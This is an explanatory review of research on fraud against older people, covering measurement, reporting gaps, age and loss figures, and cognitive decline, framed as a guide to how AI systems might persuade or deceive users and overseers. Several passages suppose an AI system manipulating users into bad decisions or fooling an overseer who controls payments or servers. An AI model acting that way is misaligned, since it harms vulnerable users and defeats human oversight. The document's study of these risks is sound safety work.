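# What fraud against older people predicts about AI persuasion of users and overseers

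## How is susceptibility to fraud defined and measured?

Fraud means obtaining money, property or information by deceit. Psychologists, criminologists and researchers on ageing have spent decades asking which older people fall for it, and under what conditions. Americans aged 60 and over reported losing about $3 billion to fraud in 2025, up from about $600 million in 2020, according to figures from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency (summarised in Rijo, 2026, *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress*).

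AI systems now hold persuasive conversations with ordinary users and with the people whose job is to check what those systems do. Research on who falls for fraud, and when, may help predict whom an AI system could talk into a bad decision. That depends largely on what the researchers measured, because they have used the same terms for several different things.

US federal agencies have no common definition of a scam and no single estimate of how many scams occur, according to *Government-wide Strategy Expeditiously Needed to Counter Scams* (Bagdoyan, 2026), testimony for the US Government Accountability Office. The testimony describes scams as a method of committing fraud that uses deception or manipulation for financial gain. The office had recommended that the agencies produce a common definition and a single estimate, but the FBI disagreed.

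*Susceptibility* is how likely a person is to believe or comply with a deceptive approach once it arrives. It differs from *exposure*, which is how often fraudulent approaches reach the person, and from *victimisation*, which is the actual loss of money, data or control. Victimisation depends on exposure as well as susceptibility, so a very susceptible person whom no fraudster ever contacts loses nothing, and a sceptical person who gets ten calls a day may eventually be deceived.

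### Strangers and people in a position of trust

*Financial Fraud against Older People in Hong Kong* distinguishes fraud by strangers from exploitation by relatives and caregivers, a division that goes back to 2004. *Financial Fraud and Deception in Aging* defines financial exploitation as the misuse or illegal acquisition of an older person's funds or property, typically by someone in a position of trust. Liu, Wood and colleagues (2021), in *Risk Factors of Financial Exploitation Versus Scam*, made the same distinction and said that few studies had examined the risk factors empirically. However, some authors treat fraud as one form of exploitation, so a "risk factor for exploitation" in one paper may have little to do with fraud by strangers.

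The mechanisms differ, because a nephew with power of attorney already has access to the money and doesn't need to convince anyone. *Current situation and influencing factors of economic exploitation of the older adult* analysed survey answers from 455 older people and found more exploitation among those who had trouble with everyday tasks. It attributed this to their dependence on others for handling money, which suggests that much of the risk comes from other people's access to it.

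A stranger has no access to the victim's accounts and has to persuade the victim to make the transfer or read out the code. A chatbot that steers a user towards a poor investment also has to rely on persuasion, so fraud by strangers is the closer comparison. The match is imperfect, because an AI assistant that someone has used daily for a year, and that can operate their accounts, starts to resemble the nephew who already has access.

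### From exposure to loss

Bagdoyan describes a scam as a sequence in which the scammer makes contact, engages the target with a story, and then asks for payment. DeLiema, Fletcher and colleagues point out in *Exposed to Scams* that some targets never engage, while others engage for a while, recognise the deception and stop. Shang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *The psychology of the internet fraud victimization of older adults*, describe a more detailed sequence for online fraud, in which the target receives a message, assesses whether it is authentic, comes to trust it, and makes a bad decision.

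The steps matter because a factor that predicts one may not predict the next. The clearest data come from *Does One Size Fit All?* (DeLiema, Li and colleagues, 2022), which surveyed 1,375 American and Canadian consumers who had reported a scam to the Better Business Bureau, a non-profit that collects complaints about businesses. Roughly 650 had ignored the approach, and 719, a little over half, had responded. Of those who responded, 307 (about 43%) lost money.

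Loneliness was linked to different steps in different types of scam. In scams that promise something good, such as a prize or a romance, lonelier people were more likely to respond, but those who responded were no more likely than other responders to lose money. In scams that threaten something bad, such as an arrest over unpaid tax, lonelier people were more likely both to respond and to pay. Financially fragile people, meaning those who could not find $2,000 within 30 days in an emergency, were less likely to respond to threats but more likely to lose money to promises. A study that recorded only whether each person was a victim would combine these results and might find no association.

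Two findings were more consistent across scam types. People who had already heard of the particular scam were safer, and people who thought the fraudster seemed "official" were more likely to lose money. The second finding is weaker than it looks because the researchers asked only people who had responded to the fraudster, and asked them afterwards. The sample also leaves out anyone who never realised they had been cheated or who told no one.

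Everyone in that survey had been a target, so it doesn't measure exposure, which is the hardest link to observe. In its report on older consumers, the FTC (2025) noted that people aged 80 and over reported losing far more to scams that began with a phone call than to scams that began any other way, while the over-60s as a whole reported losing the most to scams that began on social media. Callers may reach the oldest people more often, or a live voice may persuade them better than an advertisement does, and the loss figures fit either explanation.

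### Four kinds of measure

**Official complaints** are the largest source and the most skewed. According to Rijo, only about 46% of the fraud reports that the FTC's database received in 2025 gave an age. Most victims never appear in the database. In *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?*, Anderson (2021) found that victims complained to someone beyond family and friends in about 45% of cases, but the FTC cites a figure of only 4.8% for complaints to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. Researchers got similarly low figures when they searched the complaints database for known victims from nine FTC cases. They found 2.0% of victims where the average loss was under $1,000, and 6.7% where it was higher.

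None of those nine cases had an average loss of $10,000 or more, yet losses of that size made up 93% of the dollars reported in 2024. Any estimate of total losses therefore depends mostly on how often large losses go unreported. The FTC estimated that older Americans lost $81.5 billion that year if large losses go unreported at the rate estimated from the nine cases, and $10.1 billion if everyone who lost $10,000 or more filed a report.

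Complaint data also reflect both how people respond to fraud and how readily they report it. About 74% of the fraud reports from older adults in 2024 described scams in which they lost no money, and older people file these no-loss reports at a much higher rate than younger people do. The FTC says older people may be better at spotting fraud or more inclined to report it.

**Victimisation surveys** ask a sample of people directly, so they don't depend on victims having reported the fraud. But they miss victims who don't know, remember or admit what happened. In 2003 AARP, the American membership organisation for older people, surveyed people already known to have been defrauded. Half of the lottery victims and 77% of the investment victims did not say they had paid any money when asked the relevant questions.

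The wording of a survey question can distort estimates of fraud. Leguizamon, Lichtenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Fraud Prevalence and Prospective Prediction of Fraud Victimization*, used data from the Health and Retirement Study, which has interviewed older Americans every two years since 1992. The survey asks whether the person has been a victim of fraud in the past five years. The share answering yes rose from 5.0% in 2008 to 10.2% in 2022. The researchers acknowledge that some respondents may have counted failed attempts, so part of the increase could reflect more attempts rather than more losses.

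**Attitude scales and rated scenarios** measure people's disposition to fall for fraud, whether or not they have been defrauded. An attitude scale asks people how far they agree with statements about themselves. The Susceptibility to Persuasion scale (StP-II in its second version) came out of research on scam compliance and has ten parts, covering traits such as sensation seeking and attitude to risk. A scenario measure describes an offer, or in one case six offers, and asks how credible it seems. Both types are cheap to run and can be used with people who have never encountered a fraudster. However, researchers often use the scores as a proxy for victimisation, and few have checked whether high scorers later lose money.

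Leguizamon and colleagues tested whether a six-question scale of how vulnerable people feel about their finances predicts later fraud. They compared scores from 2018 with reports of fraud in 2022. A randomly chosen victim had a higher score than a randomly chosen non-victim about 70% of the time (an "area under the curve" of 0.70, where 0.50 is chance). The scale therefore has real predictive value, but it is poor at picking out individuals. Of the 96 people in the highest-scoring group, 12 reported fraud and 84 did not, while 7 victims came from the lower-scoring groups. The result rests on only 19 victims among 304 people.

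**Behavioural tests** record what people do. In field experiments that simulate phishing, researchers send people a fake password-stealing email without warning them and count who clicks. In laboratory tests, participants sort messages into genuine and fraudulent. According to *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype*, older people are consistently more vulnerable in field experiments, but laboratory results are mixed. One study found that older people were worse at telling phishing emails from safe ones, another found that they caught more of the phishing emails, and a third found that young adults gave away more on fake websites.

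Part of the reason may be that a person sorting emails for a researcher already knows that some are fake, and in real life realizing this is most of the difficulty. Field tests avoid this problem, but a click is an early step in a fraud, before the person has lost anything. A field test that sends only fake emails also cannot distinguish a discerning person from one who deletes everything.

### Discrimination and caution

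The standard remedy for that blind spot comes from signal detection theory, which separates how well people perceive a difference from how readily they report one. Suppose that every message arouses some suspicion, and that a person calls a message a scam whenever suspicion passes a threshold. Scams arouse more suspicion than honest messages on average, but the two ranges overlap. Two properties then describe the person. *Discrimination*, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the average suspicion aroused by scams and the average aroused by honest messages. *Caution*, or the criterion c, is the position of the threshold.

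Both come from two observed shares. H is the share of scams that the person calls scams, and F is the share of honest messages that the person calls scams:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about +1 and 16% becomes about −1. A d′ of 0 means the person is guessing, and a c of 0 means they don't lean either way. A negative c means a low threshold, so the person is more suspicious.

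Suppose a hypothetical person catches 80% of scams and wrongly flags 20% of honest messages. Their z(H) is 0.84 and their z(F) is −0.84, so d′ is about 1.68 and c is 0. The person then attends a fraud-awareness course and is tested again.

| | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the course | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |
| After the course | 90% | 34% | 1.69 | −0.43 |

The course has made the person more suspicious of all messages, but no better at telling scams from honest ones. An evaluation that tested only scams would show just that the share missed had halved, from 20% to 10%. On a test with 100 scams and 100 honest messages, correct answers fall slightly, from 160 to 156. In an inbox of 1,000 messages with 10 scams among them, the person catches one more scam than before the course and wrongly flags about 140 more honest messages.

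Rejecting some honest messages to catch one more scam may still be worthwhile if the scam would have taken someone's savings and the honest messages were mostly newsletters. But only a test that includes honest messages can show whether people have become better at telling the two apart or just more cautious. Kleitman, Law and Kay (2018), in *It's the deceiver and the receiver*, built such a test from 40 real-life emails, some phishing and some genuine. It scores both missed phishing emails and genuine emails mistaken for phishing. Participants also say whether they would keep each email, trash it or look into it further. The researchers built the test because no standardised measure existed, which they blamed for the conflicting results in earlier work.

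The same arithmetic could explain some of the disagreement about age. A finding that older people catch more phishing emails is equally consistent with sharper perception and with a lower threshold for calling an email suspicious. Shang and colleagues mention the possibility that older people compensate for cognitive decline by judging more cautiously, which would lower their threshold.

### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and the overseer

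Fraud is dishonest by definition, but what an AI system says to a user may not be, so comparing the two requires terms for the difference. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study that ran experiments on more than 10,000 people, provides usable ones. *Persuasion* is any communication meant to change what someone believes or does. *Rational persuasion* offers facts and reasons and leaves the person free to examine them. *Manipulation* is persuasion that works by bypassing or weakening the person's reasoning, for instance by exploiting a bias. *Deception* is manipulation that works by causing a false belief. Persuasion excludes coercion, which forcibly removes options, and nudging, which rearranges how options appear. A caller who falsely threatens a pensioner with arrest is using deception, although it looks like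 coercion, because the threat works only as long as the pensioner believes it.

Akbulut and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of harm. Manipulation always does *process harm* because it undermines a person's ability to decide for themselves. It does *outcome harm* only if it succeeds and the resulting belief or action is bad for the person. The EU's AI Act bases its ban on manipulative techniques mainly on outcomes, prohibiting those that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

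"Susceptible" has a narrower meaning in fraud research than in much of the work on AI persuasion. Fraud research has mostly counted outcomes in cases that clearly involved deceit. Experiments on AI persuasion usually measure how much people's beliefs or choices changed, and someone persuaded by a good argument has not been deceived. Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" because it cannot separate the effect of manipulation from that of honest argument.

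An *overseer* is a person whose role is to check, approve or correct what an AI system says or does, such as an engineer who reviews code that an AI agent has written. The chain from exposure to loss is shorter for overseers because their job requires both exposure and engagement. Traits that mainly predict who answers a scammer should therefore be less relevant to overseers than traits that predict who believes what they hear once in the conversation. Excessive caution is also a bigger problem for overseers. Someone who hangs up on every unknown caller loses little, but a reviewer who rejects a third of the sound work makes the system barely worth running.

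## Are older people defrauded more often than younger people?

On the evidence so far, older people are probably not defrauded more often than younger people, though they lose more money when a fraud succeeds. News stories about fraud and age usually quote total losses, which depend on both how many people lose money and how much each loses.

### What surveys find

*Prevalence of financial fraud and scams among older adults* (Burnes, Henderson and colleagues, 2017) provides the main estimate. This meta-analysis pooled the results of 12 American studies with 41,711 participants and concluded that about 5.4% of older people, or one in 18, fall victim to fraud by strangers each year.

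That figure depends heavily on how researchers ask about fraud. According to McMaster Optimal Aging's *Older adults increasingly targeted by fraud and scams*, a summary of the meta-analysis, the rate was 3.6% in studies that used a single question and 7.1% in studies that described particular kinds of fraud. It was 7.5% in the higher-quality studies. All of these rates are probably too low, because the studies mostly left out people with cognitive impairment and people in care homes, and some victims may have refused to take part.

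Forgetting may lower the figures too. *What is a capable guardian to older fraud victims?* cites two rates from the same meta-analysis: 5.4% over periods of up to one year, and 5.6% over periods of up to five. If 5.4% of people were defrauded each year, and each year's victims were random, about 24% would be defrauded at least once in five years. Repeat victims would explain part of the gap between 24% and 5.6%, and so might shorter periods counted under "up to five years", but it is hard to explain all of it unless people also forgot or didn't mention some frauds. The same problem may lower the 10.2% that Leguizamon and colleagues found for 2022, since that survey question also covers five years.

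The pooled studies also covered identity theft. Some researchers count it as fraud and others don't, which the National Institute of Justice's *Examining Financial Fraud Against Older Adults* lists among the reasons that estimates vary. A thief can copy a card number without persuading anyone, so some of the 5.4% may never have believed a false story.

None of this compares older people with younger ones, and the meta-analysis could not determine which group has the higher rate. Shang and colleagues reviewed 21 studies of online fraud and found no evidence that older people are over-represented among the victims. They traced the belief that older people are over-represented largely to news reports, such as an article in AARP's *Bulletin* that said people over 65 were an eighth of the US population but as many as a third of fraud victims. However, the review found no evidence mostly because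 the 21 studies had not set out to measure how common fraud was.

### What complaints show

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) covers complaints from people of all ages to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which takes reports of every kind of online crime, including some that involve no loss. The averages below are each group's losses divided by its number of complaints.

| Age | Complaints, 2025 | Reported losses | Average per complaint |
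|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 31,254 | $67 million | $2,100 |
| 20–29 | 112,069 | $563 million | $5,000 |
| 30–39 | 153,293 | $1.7 billion | $11,000 |
| 40–49 | 167,066 | $3.0 billion | $18,000 |
| 50–59 | 124,820 | $3.7 billion | $30,000 |
| 60 and over | 201,266 | $7.7 billion | $38,500 |

People over 60 filed the most complaints, but their age group has no upper limit and includes nearly twice as many Americans as the group in their forties. People in their forties filed about one and a half times as many complaints per person as people over 60. But the average loss rises with each older age group.

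Older people's complaints rose 37% from about 147,000 in 2024, and their losses rose 59% from nearly $4.9 billion. However, about a fifth of all complaints did not include an age, and some older complainants were reporting on behalf of a business.

The FTC's figures for 2025 support the same conclusion. People aged 60 and over filed 469,597 fraud reports, about 33% of those that gave an age (Rijo). They make up around 30% of American adults, so they report fraud roughly in proportion to their share of the adult population. Only about 123,000 of their reports, roughly a quarter, described a loss. In the previous year's data, adults under 60 were more likely than older people to report losing money, but the median loss rose with age (Fletcher 2025, *FTC Data Insights*).

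*Risk Factors and Impact of Financial Fraud on Older Adults* (DeLiema and Witt, 2022) uses the same database to compare people who reported losing money with people who reported an attempt but lost nothing. Older people were less likely than people aged 30 and under to report a loss, but when they did, they had lost hundreds of dollars more on average. The median loss for people aged 80 and over was $1,300 in 2021.

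Complaints can show which age group loses money more often only if victims of all ages are equally likely to complain, and they probably aren't. The extra no-loss reports from older people may make them look safer than they are in a comparison like DeLiema and Witt's. But people report large losses more often than small ones, and older people's losses are larger, so a complaints database should overrepresent older victims. Nobody knows which of these opposing biases is larger.

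### The answer changes with the type of scam

The next table uses FBI figures to show the over-60s' share of complaints and losses for eight types of crime, counting only complaints that stated an age. Across all types of crime, the over-60s accounted for about 25% of complaints and 46% of losses.

| Type of scam | Share of complaints from people 60+ | Share of losses |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery, sweepstakes or inheritance | 54% | 77% |
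| Tech or customer support | 53% | 59% |
| Romance and other confidence scams | 47% | 68% |
| Government impersonation | 29% | 60% |
| Investment | 28% | 49% |
| Goods not delivered or not paid for | 20% | 31% |
| Employment | 13% | 25% |
| Extortion | 11% | 48% |

Older people dominate the complaints about fake prizes and fake computer repairs, and younger people dominate those about fake jobs and extortion. Fletcher reports a similar split in the FTC's data, where adults under 60 were much more likely than older adults to report losses to online shopping, investment and job scams. But people aged 60 and over were five times as likely as younger people to report a loss to a tech support scam in 2024, according to the FTC.

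Differences in exposure could explain much of this. Few retired people are targets for a fake recruiter. A caller who claims to have found a virus is more likely to fool someone who isn't comfortable with computers, but fraudsters may also call more older people. McMaster Optimal Aging says that fraudsters target older people disproportionately. If so, and if older people still don't lose money more often, they must be resisting a larger share of the approaches they get. No agency counts the approaches, so this is a guess.

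### Why older victims lose more

In every row of that table, people aged 60 and over account for a larger share of the losses than of the complaints. So exposure to more expensive kinds of scam can't be the only reason older people lose more per complaint. Within investment fraud, the average loss per complaint rises from about $27,000 for people in their twenties to about $208,000 for people aged 60 and over.

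Sextortion, in which a criminal threatens to publish sexual images of the victim, follows the same pattern on a smaller scale. People in their twenties filed 22,061 complaints with the FBI and lost $7.3 million, or about $330 per complaint. People aged 60 and over filed only 6,121 complaints but lost $14.9 million, or about $2,400 per complaint.

The obvious explanation for older people's larger losses is that they have more to take. Novak (2026) reports in *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting for Americans* that baby boomers, now aged 62 to 80, hold about 51% of American wealth, Generation X 26% and millennials 11%. These age bands don't exactly match the FBI's, but the over-60s' share of losses, 46%, is close to their share of wealth. We would see much the same pattern if fraudsters succeeded equally often at every age and took the same fraction of each victim's wealth. We would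 also see it if they succeeded less often with older people but took a larger fraction from each, so we can't tell from the loss figures which is happening.

The pattern appears in Britain as well as the United States. Shang and colleagues cite British research in which people over 55 reported losing nearly twice as much per online fraud as the youngest victims.

Most of the losses that older Americans reported to the FTC in 2025 were under $1,000, according to Money Talks News' *Scam Losses Topped $3 Billion for Americans 60 and Older* (2026). The average was much higher, at around $24,000 ($3 billion divided by 123,000 reports of a loss). About 6% of older victims lost $100,000 or more, and they accounted for 70% of the money, according to Inland News Today's *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025* (2026). Reports of losses that large rose from 1,136 in 2020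 to 6,769 in 2025.

A few thousand very large thefts therefore account for most of the rise in total losses since 2020. We can infer little from that rise about whether the average 70-year-old has become easier to fool.

### Fraud that nobody reports

The total reported losses depend on the agency. For 2025, the FTC recorded $3 billion in reported losses by people aged 60 and over, while the FBI recorded $7.7 billion. The gap is proportionally wider for some types of fraud. For 2024, the FTC recorded $159 million in older people's reported losses to tech support scams, while the FBI recorded $982 million, although the FBI's category also includes fake customer support.

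Unreported fraud matters far more. According to Rijo, the FTC estimates that older Americans actually lost between $13.3 billion and $119.5 billion in 2025. The low estimate is more than four times the reported total, and the high one is about 40 times. The gap between the two estimates again depends mostly on unreported large losses. The FTC, quoted by Novak, calls the scale of these losses "not well understood".

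If 5.4% of the roughly 80 million Americans aged 60 or over fall victim each year, as the meta-analysis estimates, there are more than 4 million victims a year. The FTC received about 123,000 reports of a loss from people who gave an age in that range. Allowing for the many reports that give no age, the true number may be nearer 270,000, or about 6% of the estimated victims. That is within the range of reporting rates from the nine FTC cases, 2.0% to 6.7%. The comparison is rough, because the meta-analysis is from 2017 and covers some frauds that people would report elsewhere, but it suggests that the FTC's data misses well over ten older victims for every one it includes.

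Because so much fraud goes unreported, a modest difference in how readily each age group reports it could reverse the comparison between them. If 5% of each group were victims, but one older victim in 10 reported it and only one younger victim in 20 did, the rate of complaints would be twice as high among older people even though both groups were defrauded equally often.

### How much age predicts

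Age alone is a poor predictor of how often a person will lose money to fraud. The surveys don't establish a difference, and the complaints lean slightly towards younger people, by a margin that reporting habits could easily explain. Age is a much better predictor of the type of scam. A 70-year-old is more likely to be defrauded by a fake computer technician than by a fake employer. These comparisons cover whole age groups, so they don't rule out higher susceptibility among the minority of older people with cognitive decline.

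Age predicts how much people lose to fraud much better than it predicts whether they are defrauded. The average loss per complaint is nearly eight times as high for people aged 60 and over as for people in their twenties. But if wealth explains most of that difference, a rich 45-year-old probably stands to lose more than a 75-year-old living on a state pension.

This suggests that if an AI system tried to talk users into bad decisions, their age would be a poor guide to whether it succeeded but a better guide to how much they lost. Overseers don't usually risk their own savings. Their potential losses depend on what they have the authority to approve, so fooling an overseer who controls a payment system or a company's servers could cause large losses whatever the overseer's age.

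## Which mental abilities predict susceptibility?

Memory and reasoning vary more among older people than among younger people. Some older people may therefore be much easier to deceive than others, even if fraud doesn't succeed more often against older people as a group. Researchers have tested this with questionnaires, fake phishing emails and years of repeated cognitive testing. They generally find that people with weaker memory and reasoning are more susceptible, but the link is modest, and much of the evidence comes from one five-question scale and one group of people in Chicago.

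### What declines and what doesn't

Psychologists distinguish *fluid* abilities, which people use to process new information and solve unfamiliar problems, from accumulated knowledge. Fluid abilities include processing speed, working memory (holding information in mind while using it) and executive control (planning, switching between tasks and suppressing impulses). They tend to decline with age, while vocabulary and experience hold steady or grow. A scam call tests both fluid abilities and knowledge, because the target has to keep track of the caller's story under pressure, and it helps to know that tax offices don't take payment in gift cards.

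Disease can cause a much steeper decline than normal ageing. Mild cognitive impairment (MCI) is a measurable loss of ability, greater than normal for the person's age but too mild to count as dementia. According to figures in Han (2026), in *Financial Decision Making in Older Age*, about 7% of people aged 60 to 64 have MCI, and 25% of those aged 80 to 84 do. Alzheimer's disease affects about 5% of people aged 65 to 74 and 35% of those aged 85 and over. Most people in their sixties and seventies have neither condition, so results from a group of 80-year-olds may not apply to them.

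Several fluid abilities seem to matter for detecting deception. *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype* reviews research in which older people with weaker memory and slower processing rated themselves as more susceptible to scams. People with weaker executive control were worse at detecting deception, especially from the age of 80. Analytic thinking, the habit of reasoning through a claim before accepting it, also seems to matter. In an article published by WLRN (2024), phishing researchers report that people aged about 70 and over are worse at spotting false news stories if their analytic thinking has declined. This is only indirect evidence about fraud, because readers of a false news story aren't asked for money.

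### The Chicago studies

The Rush Memory and Aging Project has followed older people in the Chicago area, mostly residents of retirement communities, since 1997. Researchers test the participants every year and examine their brains after death. The project's collaboration with the FINRA Foundation, an American investor-education body, has produced more than 20 papers, briefs and infographics on ageing and decision-making (Mottola, Yu and Boyle, 2024).

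*Poor Decision Making Is a Consequence of Cognitive Decline among Older Persons* (Boyle, Yu and colleagues, 2012) studied 420 people without dementia, whose average age was 83.5. Each had taken a set of 19 cognitive tests at least twice, over an average of 5.5 years. The researchers combined the tests into a single score, calculated how fast each person's score had changed, and compared those rates with answers to a five-question scale of susceptibility to scams.

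People whose cognition had declined faster scored as more susceptible. The researchers adjusted for age, sex, education and starting level of cognition, and the link remained when they also adjusted for income and race. Declining one standard deviation faster was associated with the same difference in susceptibility score as being about five years older. The link also held among the 334 people with no cognitive impairment, although the same extra decline was equivalent to only about three years of age for them, based on the paper's coefficients.

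Five years of age make little difference to scores on the scale. Each additional year adds 0.019 points, so five years add about 0.1 points on a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 0.7. Decline was more strongly linked to scores on a test that had participants compare health plans and mutual funds, where the same extra decline was equivalent to seven years of age.

The team later asked whether susceptibility predicts dementia. In a 2019 study in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, they gave the scale to 935 people without dementia and followed them for about six years. According to Rush University's *Scam Susceptibility May Be Early Sign of Dementia*, 152 people developed Alzheimer's dementia and another 255 developed mild cognitive impairment (MCI), and people with low "scam awareness" had twice the risk of each. Lincoln Daily News (2019) reported smaller increases of 56% for Alzheimer's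 and 47% for MCI. The smaller figures probably compare people whose scores differ by one point, while the larger figure compares people near opposite ends of the scale.

The researchers also examined the brains of 264 participants who had died, and found more of the changes typical of Alzheimer's in those who had scored low on scam awareness. The link between low scam awareness and later impairment did not depend on overall cognitive function, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Poor scam awareness may be associated with increased risk of dementia*. But the researchers excluded more than half of the people who were initially eligible, and didn't check whether the scale predicts actual victimisation.

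Boyle, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scam susceptibility is associated with a markedly accelerated onset of Alzheimer's disease*, extended the work to 1,092 people. Over an average of five years, 188 of them developed Alzheimer's dementia. The researchers then used a statistical model to estimate the average age of onset for people with different susceptibility scores.

| Susceptibility score at the start | Estimated onset, everyone (1,092) | Estimated onset, people with no impairment at the start (770) |
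|---|---|---|
| Low (1.6) | 98.2 years | 100.2 years |
| Middle (2.8) | 93.7 years | 96.3 years |
| High (3.6) | 90.9 years | 93.6 years |

The gap between high and low scorers was about seven years. Few people live to 98, so the ages are better read as a difference in risk than as a forecast for any individual. Boyle and her colleagues warn that their scale may not be the best tool for predicting impairment in individuals.

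All three studies drew on the same project, and many of the same people probably took part in more than one, so the studies are not independent confirmations. The participants were mostly white, well educated and in their seventies or eighties.

### Tests with fake phishing emails

A questionnaire records what people say about themselves. Natalie Ebner and her colleagues have instead run field tests with fake phishing emails.

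In *Uncovering Susceptibility Risk to Online Deception in Aging*, Ebner, Ellis and colleagues (2020) found that among people aged 75 to 89, those with weaker short-term episodic memory (memory for recent events or material) were more likely to click on the links. They did not report this pattern for people aged 62 to 74 or for young adults. This fits the idea that memory matters mainly once it has declined a good deal.

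*Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype* describes a later experiment by Didem Pehlivanoglu, Ebner and others with 182 adults aged 18 to 90. The researchers sent each person two fake emails a day for 30 days. Participants got one point if they ever opened an email, another if they ever clicked on a link and a third if they ever submitted information. They later sorted 40 emails in the laboratory, half of them phishing, and the researchers used the results to score each person's discrimination (d′).

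Older people did worse on both tests. In the field test, the odds of a higher susceptibility score roughly tripled over a 40-year age difference. In the laboratory, the same age difference lowered d′ by about 0.32. For someone with no bias towards calling emails phishing or safe, that means catching about 75% of phishing emails instead of 80%, and wrongly flagging about 25% of safe ones instead of 20%. The difference is real but small. Because it comes from comparing people of different ages at one time, some of it may reflect generation rather than ageing.

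The researchers also tested participants for APOE ε4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. Older carriers with weaker working memory were particularly vulnerable on both tests, but working memory made no such difference among people without the variant. None of the participants had been diagnosed with Alzheimer's. One interpretation is that the disease was affecting some carriers' judgement before it became obvious.

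That interpretation needs more evidence. Only 46 participants carried the variant, and their average age was 42, so the result depends on a small number of older carriers. The researchers tested seven cognitive measures, and only working memory showed the effect. With so many comparisons, its p-values (0.036 and 0.042) would be easy to get by chance. Episodic memory, which had predicted clicking in Ebner's earlier experiment, didn't predict phishing vulnerability in this study.

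The field score is also a lenient measure of being deceived, because opening an email earns a point and may reflect only curiosity. Laboratory and field scores agreed only weakly (r = −0.21), so one accounts for about 4% of the variation in the other. But both tests point in the same direction as the Chicago questionnaires, and neither depends on people describing themselves accurately.

### The Japanese study

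By contrast, Ueno, Daiku and colleagues (2021), in *Mild Cognitive Decline Is a Risk Factor for Scam Vulnerability*, found that older people with and without cognitive decline scored almost the same on a new scale of vulnerability to scams. They interviewed 50 people with cognitive decline, including some with mild dementia, and 51 without. The groups averaged 4.9 and 4.6 out of a possible 18.

In the group with decline, people with *better* general cognition were more vulnerable (β = −0.46). The coefficient is negative because higher scores on the cognitive test mean more errors. A person who did ten points better on that 70-point test would score about 1.6 points higher on the vulnerability scale. In the group without decline, cognition didn't predict vulnerability.

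Ueno and colleagues suggest that people with mild decline can follow a scammer's story but judge it poorly, while people with more severe decline can't follow it well enough to be taken in. Sergeyev, Heller-Wight and colleagues (2026), in *Practical judgment in aging*, describe a similar "inverted U", in which vulnerability rises with early decline and then falls. They add that people with severe impairment are less independent, so they have less contact with fraudsters. Less contact would protect a person's savings without making the person any harder to deceive.

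Sergeyev and colleagues studied 93 older people in Omaha, and their results fit the first half of that curve. Relatives and friends rated people with no cognitive problems as the least vulnerable to exploitation, with an average score of 3.3. The average was 7.1 for people who had noticed a decline that tests did not detect, and 6.5 for people with MCI. The gap between the last two groups was too small to mean much. The study included nobody with dementia, so it couldn't show whether vulnerability later falls.

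A loss of self-awareness could also explain the Japanese result. The scale asks people whether tempting offers interest them and whether a stranger's strong tone would frighten them. Someone whose memory and insight have deteriorated may no longer notice these weaknesses, and so would report fewer of them without being any safer.

The result could also be a fluke. The researchers used a stepwise procedure to choose among 20 possible predictors with data from only 50 people, and this method often picks up chance patterns. Answers to the original nine questions were only weakly related to one another (a reliability of 0.34, where 1 is perfect), so they dropped three questions, including one about answering the phone immediately.

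The paper also contradicts itself. β is −0.46 in the abstract but −0.06 in the results section, and only −0.46 is compatible with a model that explains 32% of the variation. The paper concludes that men were more vulnerable, but its stated coding (1 for women, 2 for men) and negative coefficient imply that women were.

An earlier study of people with mild cognitive impairment, which Ueno and colleagues cite, found instead that those with lower cognition were more vulnerable. The Japanese study is therefore weak evidence that severe decline protects anyone. It gives stronger reason to doubt that questionnaires work the same way at every stage of decline.

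### Experience and overconfidence

Some research suggests that young adults are not the safest group, although they would be if only fluid abilities mattered. *Phishing suspiciousness in older and younger adults* describes an online study in which people aged 18 to 25 were less suspicious of phishing than others. Differences in education, perceived financial risk, and experience with phishing and the internet explained most of the effect of age.

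Knowing how a particular fraud works seems to be more useful than knowing a lot in general. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues gave participants a 60-question quiz on subjects such as biology and capital cities, and the scores didn't predict who fell for phishing. But people in the Better Business Bureau survey who had already heard of a particular scam were less likely to lose money to it.

Experience may also make people overconfident. Ueno and colleagues cite research by Gamble and colleagues in which older fraud victims showed cognitive decline and overestimated their financial knowledge, compared with non-victims. Someone who overestimates their knowledge may feel no need to ask anyone before investing.

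Overconfidence doesn't seem to be a normal part of ageing, though. Being Patient's *One Factor That Makes Older Adults More Vulnerable to Fraud* describes a ten-year study of roughly 2,800 older people who completed everyday financial tasks, such as working out a discount, and rated their own ability. Performance declined with age, but people without dementia, including those with MCI, judged their abilities realistically and became more aware of them over time. The 87 people who developed dementia often misjudged how well they had done.

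Confidence can also be justified. In the email test by Kleitman and colleagues, participants who were more confident in their answers about phishing emails were somewhat more accurate (r = 0.24). Those who caught more phishing emails tended to be worse at recognising genuine ones (r = −0.29), which suggests that many of them were just more cautious. A gap between confidence and performance is a more useful warning sign than confidence alone, and measuring it requires a test as well as a questionnaire.

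### Cause, early sign or artefact?

The title of the 2012 Chicago paper calls poor decision-making a consequence of cognitive decline. The researchers measured the decline first, which is consistent with that claim, but they measured susceptibility only once, at the end. People who scored as susceptible at 83 may have been just as trusting at 50, so the study can't show that susceptibility rose as cognition fell.

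The 2025 results also make it less likely that susceptibility follows directly from weaker cognition. If it did, adjusting for cognition should have removed most of the link between susceptibility and dementia. Boyle and colleagues adjusted for cognition, sex and education, and the link shrank by only about a fifth. They argue that resisting a scam takes memory and reasoning, but also the ability to detect another person's bad intentions and control one's own emotions. Early brain disease could damage these skills before ordinary cognitive tests detect anything, in which case the disease would cause both cognitive decline and susceptibility.

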